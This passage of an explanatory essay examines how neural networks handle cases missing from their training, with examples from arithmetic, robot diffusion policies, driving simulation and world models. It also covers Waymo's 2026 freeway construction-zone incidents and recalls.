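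The finished network represented each number as an angle, much like the position of a hand on a clock with 113 hours. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and a full turn drops out by itself, which leaves the remainder. The network combined the angles using the school identity

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y,$$

and chose the answer whose angle fitted best. It did this for a handful of clocks running at different speeds, so that a near miss on one would show up on another. When Nanda and colleagues disabled the parts of the network that carried these waves, its performance collapsed.

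Hu and colleagues replied by running their removal test on a similar network and task from a follow-up study, in which the answers were remainders after division by 59. The network had reached 100% accuracy after training on a random 80% of the sums. Hu and colleagues trained it on about 92% of the sums, leaving out one square, and did this five times. Test accuracy rose late in training, as in grokking, but a hole of wrong answers remained in the left-out square.

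The earlier finding still stands, because Nanda and colleagues found an algorithm inside one particular network, and results from a different network trained on different data don't change that. But the reply shows that training may fail to find the algorithm when the missing examples all lie together. That matters more for unprecedented situations, because the scenes missing from driving recordings are more like a missing square than a random sample. For example, a fleet that has never encountered two disagreeing officers hasn't encountered any variants of that scene either.

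### Rules and exemplars in the same model

Language models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compared how models use examples in the prompt with how they use examples stored in their weights during training. The stimuli were strings of numbers with two features, but the design is easy to adapt to the junction.

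| Officer's signal | Traffic light | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| Raised palm | Red | Stop |
| Raised palm | Green | Stop |
| Wave | Green | Go |
| Wave | Red | ? |

The officer's signal alone explains the first three rows, so a model that uses the simplest rule outputs "go" in the fourth. A model that compares whole examples is equally likely to output "stop" or "go", because the new case shares a red light with a "stop" example and a wave with a "go" example.

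Small transformers always followed the rule when they learned the examples through training, but when the examples were in the prompt, they compared whole examples and split their answers evenly. A language model with 70 billion weights, given examples made of colour words, shape words and nonsense labels, leaned towards the rule but did not always follow it.

This result is compatible with the hole in the addition table, where the models also learned from training but failed to follow the rule, because the two rules are very different. Chan and colleagues only required the network to ignore one of two features, and it had seen every value of both. Addition requires a procedure with carrying. A network may easily learn that the officer matters and the light doesn't, and still be unable to work out where to stop so that an ambulance can pass.

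Hu and colleagues found a related effect with examples in the prompt. They gave GPT-3.5 three-digit base-9 sums that it could rarely solve unaided, along with ten worked examples. Five were random and five differed from the question in a single digit. In all 14 test problems, removing similar examples hurt performance more than removing random ones. The researchers suggest that random examples are enough to prompt a task the model has already learned, but that it relies on similar ones when the task is unfamiliar.

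### Tracing answers to documents

There is a way to estimate the effect of deleting a document without retraining. An influence function calculates how a model's output would shift if one training document counted slightly more or less. For a document $x$ and an answer that the model finds probable to degree $f$, the influence is

$$I(x) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(x),$$

where $L(x)$ is the model's error on the document. The two gradients compare the document with the answer by asking whether they depend on the same weights, as in Domingos's kernel. The matrix $H^{-1}$ corrects for how firmly the rest of the training data holds each weight in place.

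In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied this to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They ranked five million documents from the training data by their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line.

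The models drew on the data differently for factual and mathematical questions. The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. The answer to a mathematical question almost never appeared there, even when it was somewhere in the five million documents. Instead, the influential documents often showed how to do that kind of calculation, in formulas or code. A document that helped with one slope problem also tended to help with others, while each factual question had a largely separate set of influential documents. Individual documents also mattered less for mathematics.

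This wide spread of influence points to rule-based generalisation, but the evidence is indirect, and the calculation relies on heavy approximations and covers only a sample of the training data. Ruis and colleagues did check it in a smaller setting, where deleting the most influential documents and retraining hurt accuracy more than deleting documents at random. They chose types of question that the models could already solve at least 80% of the time. The study therefore shows how models handle new numbers in a familiar kind of problem, for which people had already written down the procedure many times.

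### Robots that replay their demonstrations

Experiments on robots are more relevant to driving than experiments on arithmetic, because robot and driving policies both produce movements. The diffusion policy, a popular method for robots, starts with a random sequence of movements and removes the randomness in small steps, guided by camera images, until the sequence is usable. Developers usually train these networks on just 50 to 200 demonstrations, for so long that they overfit. Overfitting normally ruins performance on new inputs, yet these policies work well.

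He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, argue that they work because they memorise. They trained a robot arm to grasp a cup with 30 demonstrations, one for each of 30 cup positions spread over a table, leaving a square in the middle empty. Then they measured how closely each new movement $\tau$ followed the nearest demonstration $\tau_1$, compared with the gap between that demonstration and the second nearest, $\tau_2$:

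$$S = 1 - \frac{d(\tau, \tau_1)}{d(\tau_1, \tau_2)}.$$

Here $d$ is the average distance between matching points. If two demonstrations run 10 cm apart and the arm moves exactly halfway between them, the score is 0.5. If it stays 2 mm from one of them, the score is 0.98.

When the cup stood between the positions used in nearby demonstrations, the policy almost exactly replayed one demonstration, whereas a policy that generalises should blend them. It did the same when the researchers moved the cup through the empty square, slid it out of the fixed camera's view, or added clutter and shadows. Even when they replaced the fixed camera's picture with a photograph of a cat or a dog, the arm carried out a movement from its training. The robot still had some information about the task in that test, because the arm had a second camera on its wrist and the cup was in a familiar place. The score also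 doesn't measure whether the movement was the right one, and in two of the seven altered scenes in the main comparison, the policy replayed the wrong demonstration.

If the policy amounts to a lookup table, a real lookup table should do as well. He and colleagues built one that uses a small network to turn the camera images into a representation, then finds the closest stored representation and replays its movement. It matched the diffusion policy on the familiar cup positions, succeeding every time, with 0.34% of the computing time per decision and less than 1% of the memory. It can also warn when no stored scene is close to the current one. A version that compared raw pixels succeeded only 63% of the time on the real robot, which again shows that the measure of similarity matters a great deal.

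Grasping a cup is an easy test, and lookup does worse on harder ones. In *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, Mishra and Manchester (2026) ran the diffusion process directly on stored demonstrations, without a trained network, so each movement came from a weighted average of them. They compared this method with copying a single nearby demonstration and with published results for trained diffusion policies. All the policies received exact object positions instead of images.

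| Success rate | Moving a can | Fitting a square nut | Two-arm transport | Hanging a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying one nearby demonstration | 2% | 14% | 1% | 7% |
| Weighted average, no training | 29% | 80% | 59% | 20% |
| Trained diffusion policy (convolutional network) | 96% | 93% | 82% | 30% |

Averaging comes much closer to the trained policy than copying does. When several demonstrations resemble the present scene, the average blends them, but when few do, the nearest one dominates, as explained earlier with the Gaussian kernel. Mishra and Manchester report that trained policies do the same, and that on one task the trained and averaging policies got stuck in the same loop in the same corner of the workspace. The large gap between the two on the can task, where starting positions vary most, suggests that training adds something a fixed distance formula lacks.

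Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, offer a different explanation of why these policies work. They tested closely related policies on 28 sets of tasks and found that ordinary networks, which predict the movement in a single pass, did about as well once they had the same internal design, except on tasks that demand high precision. On those tasks, refining the movement in more than one step, with some randomness during training, helped the policy produce plausible movements in unfamiliar scenes. Their measure of plausibility deliberately ignores how far a movement is from the nearest demonstrations, so it cannot distinguish a replayed movement from a sensible new one. Both explanations could be true, since any replayed demonstration is also a plausible movement.

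### What networks output far from their data

Replay is only one of the things a network can do when no training example is close. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu et al., 2020) studied plain networks built from ReLU units, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Along any straight path away from the training data, each unit eventually settles into either always passing on its input or always outputting zero, and from there the network's output follows a straight line. A network trained on $y = x^2$ between −1 and 1 might continue with the slope it had at the edge, giving about 19 at $x = 10$ instead of the correct 100.

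Xu and colleagues proved that such networks approach the straight line quickly. They can therefore extrapolate correctly if the true relation is linear and the training data cover every direction. For other relations, the designer has to build the right non-linear step into the network, much as Courtois and colleagues did in their experiment with marks in a row.

For images and text, by contrast, Kang and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that networks' outputs often drifted towards one constant answer as the inputs were made stranger, for instance by adding more noise. This answer was close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. Strange inputs tended to produce weaker signals inside the network, so constant terms that don't depend on the input largely determined the output.

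In the theorem, the input numbers grow without limit, whereas in the experiments, pixel values stay within their usual range but no longer form patterns that the network responds to. A strange road scene is more like the inputs in the experiments. If a driving network trained on squared error responded to such a scene with a constant answer, that answer would be the average of all recorded driving, perhaps straight ahead at a moderate speed, which would not necessarily be safe. Kang and colleagues suggest using this effect by setting up the training so that the best guess made without using the input is a cautious action.

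All of this assumes that we can tell when an input is far from the data. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) questioned the usual way of deciding this. By a common definition, a network interpolates when a new input lies inside the convex hull of the training data (the smallest region without dents that contains every example), but in high dimensions new inputs almost never do.

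Suppose that each scene consists of 3,000 independent measurements and the memory holds 1,000 scenes. The chance that a new scene falls within the recorded range on any single measurement is 999/1001. The chance that it does so on all 3,000 is (999/1001)^3000, or about 0.25%. The chance that it lies inside the convex hull of the recorded scenes is even lower, because a scene can be within range on every measurement and still be outside the hull.

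Real measurements are not independent, which weakens the effect, but Balestriero and colleagues reported that test images for standard tasks also fall outside the convex hull of the training images. Networks classify most of these images correctly, so extrapolation in this geometric sense is routine and does not by itself show that a network will fail. Success on such images is also no evidence that a network can handle a scene that is new in the features that determine the right action.

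### What decides which behaviour appears

Whether a network can handle problems missing from its training depends heavily on how large the gap is relative to the spacing of the examples. GPT-2 stopped failing on the missing problems when Hu and colleagues shrank the square they had removed from 20 numbers across to 10, because every problem then had training examples close enough to it. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained a network with 9.5 million weights to generate points on the outline of a star. From 20 examples it reproduced only those 20 points, and from 100,000 it drew the whole star. They accept that robot policies trained on much larger datasets may generalise in the same way, though in 2025 they thought this was beyond the state of the art.

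Earlier training on other material can make up for a shortage of examples. *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, the 2026 conference version of that study, compared three kinds of policy trained on the same demonstrations. The diffusion policy replayed the demonstrations, while ACT blended them but broke down in unfamiliar scenes. GR00T, a large model already trained on many other robot tasks, blended them and also coped with unfamiliar scenes. The slides for the talk by He, Sznaier Camps and colleagues (2026) describe its behaviour in those scenes as a mix of blending and memorisation, so even this model still relied partly on replay.

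The kind of training matters too. Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on problems that only a rule could solve, and it switched from comparing examples to following rules. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that pretraining on text generated by simple algorithms improves particular reasoning skills, and that which skills improve depends on the algorithm. Recordings of driving contain fewer problems that require a rule. On most roads at most times, doing what drivers did in similar scenes gives the right answer, so training does little to make a network learn anything else.

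Larger models follow rules more often, but size alone doesn't seem to be enough. In the experiments with colours and shapes, a language model with one billion weights only compared examples, one with seven billion slightly favoured the rule, and one with 70 billion favoured it more. But Chan and colleagues found no change when they enlarged the transformers they had trained on artificial data. They suggest that language contains many rule-like patterns that only large models learn.

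The same model can behave differently from one task to the next, as Llama did when letters replaced digits. A driving network is likely to vary in the same way. It may train on millions of ordinary red lights, enough to learn what matters about them, but on only a few dozen scenes with an officer. In those scenes, it would be more like the robot with 30 cups.

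## How many cases driving needs, and whether simulation can supply them

If a driving network tends to copy its closest examples in situations where it has only a few, the obvious remedy is to collect more. This is hard because of what engineers call the long tail, the many kinds of event that are each rare but together common enough to matter.

### How fast driving uses up the surprises

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd event on the roads, such as an officer waving cars through a red light or a sofa in the fast lane, and a car meets each kind once per 100 million miles on average. The car then meets an odd event of some kind about every 10,000 miles. If the events occur independently, the chance that a given kind has not turned up after $m$ million miles is $e^{-m/100}$.

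| Miles driven | Kinds never seen | Average miles to the next new kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 million | 3,679 | 27,000 |
| 200 million | 1,353 | 74,000 |
| 500 million | 67 | 1.5 million |

After 100 million miles the fleet has met about 10,000 odd events, yet 37% of the kinds are still missing from its recordings. If it drives a million miles a week, it will meet about 37 new kinds in the following week. On these numbers, enough driving would eventually cover nearly every kind, since a billion miles would probably leave at most one unseen. For comparison, the robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reported nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles when it announced its simulator, the Waymo World Model.

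Nobody knows the real number of kinds, but a fleet can estimate how much it is missing from its own log. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found the method while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. In the form given in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the Good-Turing estimate is

$$P(\text{next event is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{n},$$

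where $n$ is the number of events in the log and $N_1$ is the number of kinds that occur in it exactly once. To see why this works, take each event out of the log in turn and ask whether the rest of the log contains another of its kind. The events that would have been new are the ones that occur once. In the example, about 3,679 of the 10,000 logged events are one-offs, so the estimate is 37%, which matches the table.

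The estimate assumes independent samples from one unchanging source. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that, under this assumption, its bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Driving logs break the assumption. If thirty cars from one fleet pass the same parade, the log records it thirty times, so it doesn't count as a one-off and the estimate comes out too low. Moving to a new city changes the source. The estimate also depends on how finely someone sorts events into kinds, because if every parade counts as its own kind, nearly everything is new.

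One sighting is probably too few for a network to learn from. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the method to kinds that have fewer than a minimum number of examples. If that minimum is five, 99.6% of the odd events in the example would still belong to kinds with too few examples after 100 million miles. After a billion miles, about 3% would.

### Heavier tails

The table assumed that all the kinds are equally common and that none is extremely rare. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Philip Koopman (2018) showed how much rarity matters by comparing two imaginary worlds in which a car meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles. The first world has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing turns up every kind about ten times, and engineers can fix them all. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring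 once per 100 billion miles. The same billion miles turns up about 1% of them, and fixing all of those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

The Good-Turing estimate can distinguish these two worlds. Both logs contain about 1,000 surprises, but almost none in the first log occurred only once, while about 990 in the second did. The estimated chance that the next surprise is new is therefore near zero for the first log and 99% for the second. A developer could run this check on its own data. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. His blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) claims that if the tail is heavy, a cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never reach acceptable safety.

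One reason to expect a heavy tail is that ordinary things can combine to make a rare event. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, describes a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding up the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it to "slow". Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but 200 ordinary features can form about 1.3 million combinations of three, which is one argument for modelling the parts separately. That count overstates the problem, though nobody can say by how much, because most of the combinations don't change what the car should do. Koopman adds that training on a known edge case sometimes fails to fix it.

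### Why a recorded rare event teaches so little

In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) explain how a network can fail to learn from a rare event even when the event is in its training data. They start from the average American driver's crash rate, about 1.9 crashes per million miles.

Training adjusts the network's weights by averaging the corrections that a batch of examples calls for. If one example in a million is safety-critical, then about 999 out of every 1,000 batches of 1,000 examples contain no critical example at all. Liu and Feng consider the case where the corrections from ordinary examples cancel out on average, so that they add noise and no signal. If critical examples make up a fraction $\rho$ of the data, and individual corrections are about equally large in both groups, they prove that

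$$\text{variance using all examples} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho} \times \text{variance using critical examples only}.$$

At a rate of one in a million, the variance is a million times larger and the typical error is a thousand times larger, but the signal stays the same size.

In the later journal version, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) say that the variance grows exponentially with rarity. They measure rarity by the number of zeros in the odds, so an event ten times rarer brings only ten times the variance. Their two conditions are also hard to satisfy together, because ordinary corrections cancel out once a network has learned ordinary driving, but by then they are probably much smaller than the corrections from critical scenes. Liu and Feng say that neither condition has to hold strictly, and the general point still holds, but a factor of a million is likely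 too high for most of training.

Liu and Feng argue that the network needs recordings of near misses as well as crashes, to learn what separates the two. They also describe a "dilemma zone", in which cars are too unsafe to deploy widely but developers need wide deployment to make them safer. Waymo's mileage suggests that developers can get out of this zone, but at the human rate even 200 million miles would contain only about 380 crashes, about two of them fatal.

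Liu and Feng hold that the problem is rarity and that the shape of the tail is inessential. They seem right about teaching a network about a known kind of event. But Koopman's two worlds have the same overall rate of surprises, and only the shape of the tail determines whether fixing them one by one makes meaningful progress.

### Finding and altering recorded scenes

The easiest rare cases to obtain are those a fleet has already filmed. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched its logs to build a public dataset. Software had already labelled the objects, their movements and the road layout. Hand-written rules and a language model that accepts images then picked out candidate scenes in categories such as construction zones, vehicles cutting in, and debris (which includes animals and furniture). This narrowed 6,391,012 miles to 6,888, and human reviewers kept about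 30% of those, or 0.03% of the original distance.

Training on such a selection makes rare scenes about 3,000 times more frequent, which greatly reduces the problem that Liu and Feng describe. But the selection can include only scenes the fleet has filmed, and most of the search covers only categories that somebody has written down. According to Liu and Feng, Tesla's "shadow mode" avoids the second limit by flagging moments when the human driver acts differently from how the software would have acted. They found no details of it in the literature.

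A developer can also turn a recording of ordinary driving into a dangerous scene. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) reconstruct recorded scenes, change them into photorealistic near-collisions, and supply an evasive path for the car to imitate. They trained two driving models on the results. One of them, UniAD, improved substantially in open-loop tests, in which the system's actions do not affect what it sees next. It improved only modestly in a closed-loop test, in which they do, so it had apparently learned to produce paths that scored better without getting much better at escaping collisions.

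### Searching for scenes that make a car fail

In adversarial search, a program moves the other road users until the driving model crashes, and the developer then trains the model on the scenes that caused crashes. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) makes this more efficient by training a simplified copy of the driving model, which the program uses to calculate which change to a scene would do the most harm. Each driving model's collision rate in a separate closed-loop test fell most after training on scenes generated against that same model.

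The search thus finds the weak spots of one driver more than it finds dangers in general. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) reports this as a limitation of its generator, which mainly detected the failures of one policy and did not transfer to unseen policies. A developer would have to search again after every major retraining, which is a drawback but does not make the method unworkable.

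A worse problem is that the easiest way to cause a crash is often to make it unavoidable. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) gives the example of a car that suddenly rams the system's car from a blind spot. Training on unavoidable crashes makes a policy worse at ordinary driving, so the search has to favour scenes that a good driver could survive.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) combines the search and the training in one loop and examines whether the safety gains transfer to real long-tail events. Its experiments all ran in a simulator, on scenes converted from Waymo's recordings. Such a simulator represents vehicles and pedestrians by their positions and speeds, and the search can vary only those. It could not produce two police officers giving contradictory signals, because the simulator does not represent hand gestures.

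### Generating scenes that nobody filmed

A generative world model can simulate a wider range of situations. It is a network trained on video to predict how a scene will develop given the actions taken, and it generates each new camera image itself. Waymo built its model on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Genie 3 had been trained on a very large and varied set of videos, which covered far more than Waymo's cars had recorded. Waymo then trained it further to produce matching lidar readings. Waymo's announcement shows simulated scenes with an elephant, a lion, a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus.

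Other developers have published comparable systems, including *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), *X-World 1.6* (2026) and *HelloWorld* (2026). *HelloWorld* has two billion weights and generates seven camera views and lidar data, following a planned path and a description of the scene.

| System | Takes in | Puts out | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Driving actions, scene layout, text, ordinary dashcam video | Camera images and lidar | Example videos, no measurements |
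| *NVIDIA OmniDreams* | A first image, text, a map with a box for each road user, its own recent images | Up to four camera views in real time | Comparison with another simulator on 501 scenes |
| *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* | Driving actions and scene information | Seven camera views, shown for 45 seconds | Scores for similarity to real video |
| *X-World 1.6* | Recent images, the car's new position, scene conditions | The next camera images | Road testers' impressions of a policy trained in it |

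NVIDIA's evidence is the most detailed. It trained OmniDreams on about 21,000 hours of driving from 15 countries, then tested four driving policies in it and in NuRec, an older simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. Both simulators ranked the policies in the same order, but this was fairly easy to achieve because three of the four were the same model with four, two and one cameras. NVIDIA also counted a collision only if the car was within four metres of the real car's path, where a simulator has to generate the least unrecorded detail. Further from that path, OmniDreams' video stayed much closer to real footage than NuRec's did, though this measures how the scene looks, not whether the other drivers behave as people would.

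When NVIDIA's researchers pasted an unusual object into the first image, the video tended to break down, because the map had no box for the object and so contradicted the image. After they trained another version with boxes removed at random, the object moved plausibly. But a car trained on such a video learns from the model's prediction of how, say, an elephant walks, which nobody has checked against many real examples of elephants on roads.

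NVIDIA also turned OmniDreams into a driving policy. It collided in 4.2% of test runs, compared with 6.9% for a policy about five times its size. Learning to predict video evidently helps with driving, although most of the gain came from fewer rear collisions, which are a familiar kind of accident.

### What the simulator's own data leave out

A world model learns from recordings too, and nearly all of them end without a crash. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested the effect of this using 100 dashcam videos of real crashes. The researchers gave each world model an image from shortly before the impact and the path the car had actually followed, then checked by eye whether the generated video contained a collision. When the image came from half a second before impact, two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in 9% and 12% of cases respectively.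 In the other cases, the car left the path it was supposed to follow, the vehicle ahead kept pace so that the gap never closed, or a van in the way vanished.

A car that practises in such a simulator can learn that dangerous driving is safe. To fix this, the researchers trained a model on ordinary driving and about 6,200 clips of real crashes, giving extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users. It produced the collision in 86% of cases. It also generated collisions in 8% of calm clips from the same dashcam collection, compared with 2% for Vista.

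Traffic simulators that predict movements instead of images have a related fault, in that they can fail to react to vehicles they don't control. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) tested a simulator that normally moves every vehicle in the scene, including the car under test. When they made that car follow its recorded path instead, it braked for a yellow light and the simulated car behind drove into it. A driving policy trained in this simulator would learn not to stop at yellow lights. In about a quarter of 4,393 scenes, taking the test car out of the simulator's control lowered the realism score by more than the gap between this simulator and the top-ranked one. Schofield and colleagues propose training the simulator with some vehicles outside its control, so that it learns to react to them.

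### Does a simulated precedent count?

Waymo says that simulating the "impossible" prepares its cars for rare situations before they encounter them. Simulation can do this because training examples don't have to be real to count as precedents, so a car trained on good simulations of elephants has a precedent for elephants on a real road.

Koopman objected in 2018 that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". In his heavy-tailed scenario, a team that thought of 10,000 kinds of surprise and fixed every one would increase the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to about 1.1 million. To double the distance, the team would have to think of and fix 50,000. Having a language model write the scene descriptions would speed this up and might produce scenes that no engineer would list. But its suggestions come from its training data, and the world model still has to render them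 correctly.

A generated scene also doesn't come with the right action attached, so someone has to supply it, either as a path to imitate or as a score for the car to maximise. The published method that *X-World 1.6* cites scores safety, progress, comfort and staying centred in the lane. Under that scoring, a car that stays put at the junction where two officers disagree hits nobody and loses a little progress, and the ambulance trapped behind it doesn't affect the score. A developer could add a penalty for blocking ambulances, but the developer would then have made the judgement. Simulation can easily apply that judgement to thousands of variants of the scene.

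The best reply is that a car does not need to practise on every kind of surprise if practice on enough of them teaches it the general concept. Elephants, lions, longhorn cattle and car-sized tumbleweeds might together teach it to slow down and leave room for anything large and unfamiliar in the road, including a camel. The earlier experiments give this some support, since networks handled cases missing from their training once they had close enough examples on every side. A simulator lets developers add examples exactly where the gaps in training are.

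The crash-trained world model is the most direct evidence. Its makers tested it on footage they had not used in training, recorded from a research van in Wisconsin as a dummy on a wheeled cart crossed in front. At each moment the model generated one video of the van carrying on and another of it braking, and a scoring formula picked the better outcome. Once the dummy had started to cross, this procedure chose to brake every time, compared with 30% of the time with Vista in the model's place. Before the crossing it was right in 90% of cases, and its three mistakes were all to brake slightly early. So what the model had learned from dashcam crashes carried over to a new vehicle and a new place. However, the test had only six trials, and a pedestrian stepping into the road is among the most familiar dangers.

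Liu and Feng point out that people learn to drive in under a hundred hours, so a huge stock of driving cases cannot be strictly necessary. A world model trained on a wide range of video may supply a little of the general experience that people draw on. That experience may help the car with obstacles, but it is doubtful that it would help with the two officers. Scenes that vary the officers' uniforms, the weather and the angle of the raised palm would teach the car to recognise officers. To learn how to act when the officers disagree, the car would also need scenes in which their purposes vary and the right action changes with them.

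A developer could test how far practice in simulation carries over to new situations by removing a broad family of simulated scenes from training, such as all those with animals, and then testing the car on them. Removing only the scenes with elephants would show little, because the car would still have trained on scenes with lions and longhorns.

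## What driverless cars have done in unusual scenes

Nobody outside the companies can retrain a commercial robotaxi with the animal scenes removed from its training data, but the cars have now driven enough on public roads to show how they behave there. Most of the public evidence concerns Waymo, which runs the largest driverless fleet in the United States.

### Crash rates and their comparison groups

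On ordinary streets, Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do. The most careful independent estimate comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Its study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same urban areas.

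Crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers were hard to compare because robotaxi companies had to report every scrape to the federal government, while people leave many minor crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 incidents involving highly automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They decided that a person would or might have reported 64 of the incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars. That gave Waymo a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, which is 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher than the human rate, based on two crashes.

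Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car can do better than that average and still drive worse than a careful person. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. None of the crashes killed anyone, but human drivers would have only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so the absence of deaths is weak evidence of safety.

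Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. They show 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse (about three, compared with 58 expected of average human drivers) and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The size of the advantage depends heavily on the baseline. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues use unadjusted police reports for the whole urban area. Waymo's own rate in the city, 0.67, is below both baselines.

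Waymo is the only American operator that publishes enough mileage to calculate comparable rates, so the incident counts for Zoox and Cruise don't show which drove more safely. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, Zoox had 53 incidents, ten of them possibly serious enough to report. Cruise, which stopped driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, had 141, 50 of them possibly serious enough to report.

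All of these figures are poor measures of how the cars handle unfamiliar situations. A crash rate, like the nearest neighbour rule's error rate, is an average that rare scenes barely affect. It also counts only contact, so a car that drives at speed past a road crew inside a line of cones without hitting anyone doesn't affect it. Both human baselines also leave out freeways, where Waymo's cars had the most problems in 2026.

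### Freeway work zones in 2026

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones, once on the 11th and five times on the 19th.

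On 18 May seven driverless cars in the Bay Area drove between cones closing a lane and into lanes where construction was under way. Elliot Slade, who rode through a construction zone in a Waymo that month, told CBS News that he saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car then sped up. Police chased it, and it eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

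Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day. In June it recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. This kind of recall is a formal notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo owns the cars and updates their software remotely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the events. New software started to reach the cars on 16 June and freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, though Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July.

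Waymo reported eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. On 6 November, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. Waymo then narrowed where its cars could drive, to keep them away from closures, but three days later three more cars drove through coned-off roadworks, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

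On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 19 November it filed another recall, for 4,488 vehicles. At the end of the month its only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo says none of the closed-lane incidents that autumn caused a collision or an injury.

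Waymo's June fix clearly didn't solve the problem, but it may have reduced the rate of incursions per mile. There were at least 13 incursions in the 38 days up to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days up to 9 November, and the DMV stressed that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action. But Waymo had added freeway rides in Austin and enlarged its California service area in the meantime, and it has not said how many freeway miles its cars drove in either period. If they drove four times as far in the autumn, the rate per mile fell by more than three quarters.

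### Not seeing a closed lane, and ranking it too low

Waymo told NHTSA that the May incursions happened because its software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" "inappropriately" gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. These two failures need different repairs.

A toy calculation separates them. Suppose a car has a hazard ahead in its own lane and could move into a lane marked off by cones. Let $p$ be the probability that the software gives to the lane being closed, $C$ the penalty for driving in a closed lane, and $H$ the penalty for staying behind the hazard. The car moves over when

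$$pC < H.$$

Let $H$ be 20. One car has a sensible penalty for closed lanes, $C = 100$, but it reads the cones badly and sets $p$ at 0.05. The expected penalty for moving over is 5, which is below $H$, so it moves over. Another car reads the cones well and sets $p$ at 0.95, but its penalty for closed lanes is only 15. Its expected penalty is 14.25, also below $H$, so a witness would see it make the same manoeuvre.

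More recordings of cones would fix the car that recognizes them poorly, but not the other car. Even if that car put the probability of a closed lane at 100%, the penalty would be 15 and it would still enter. Fixing it requires changing the penalty for entering a closed lane relative to the penalty for whatever is ahead.

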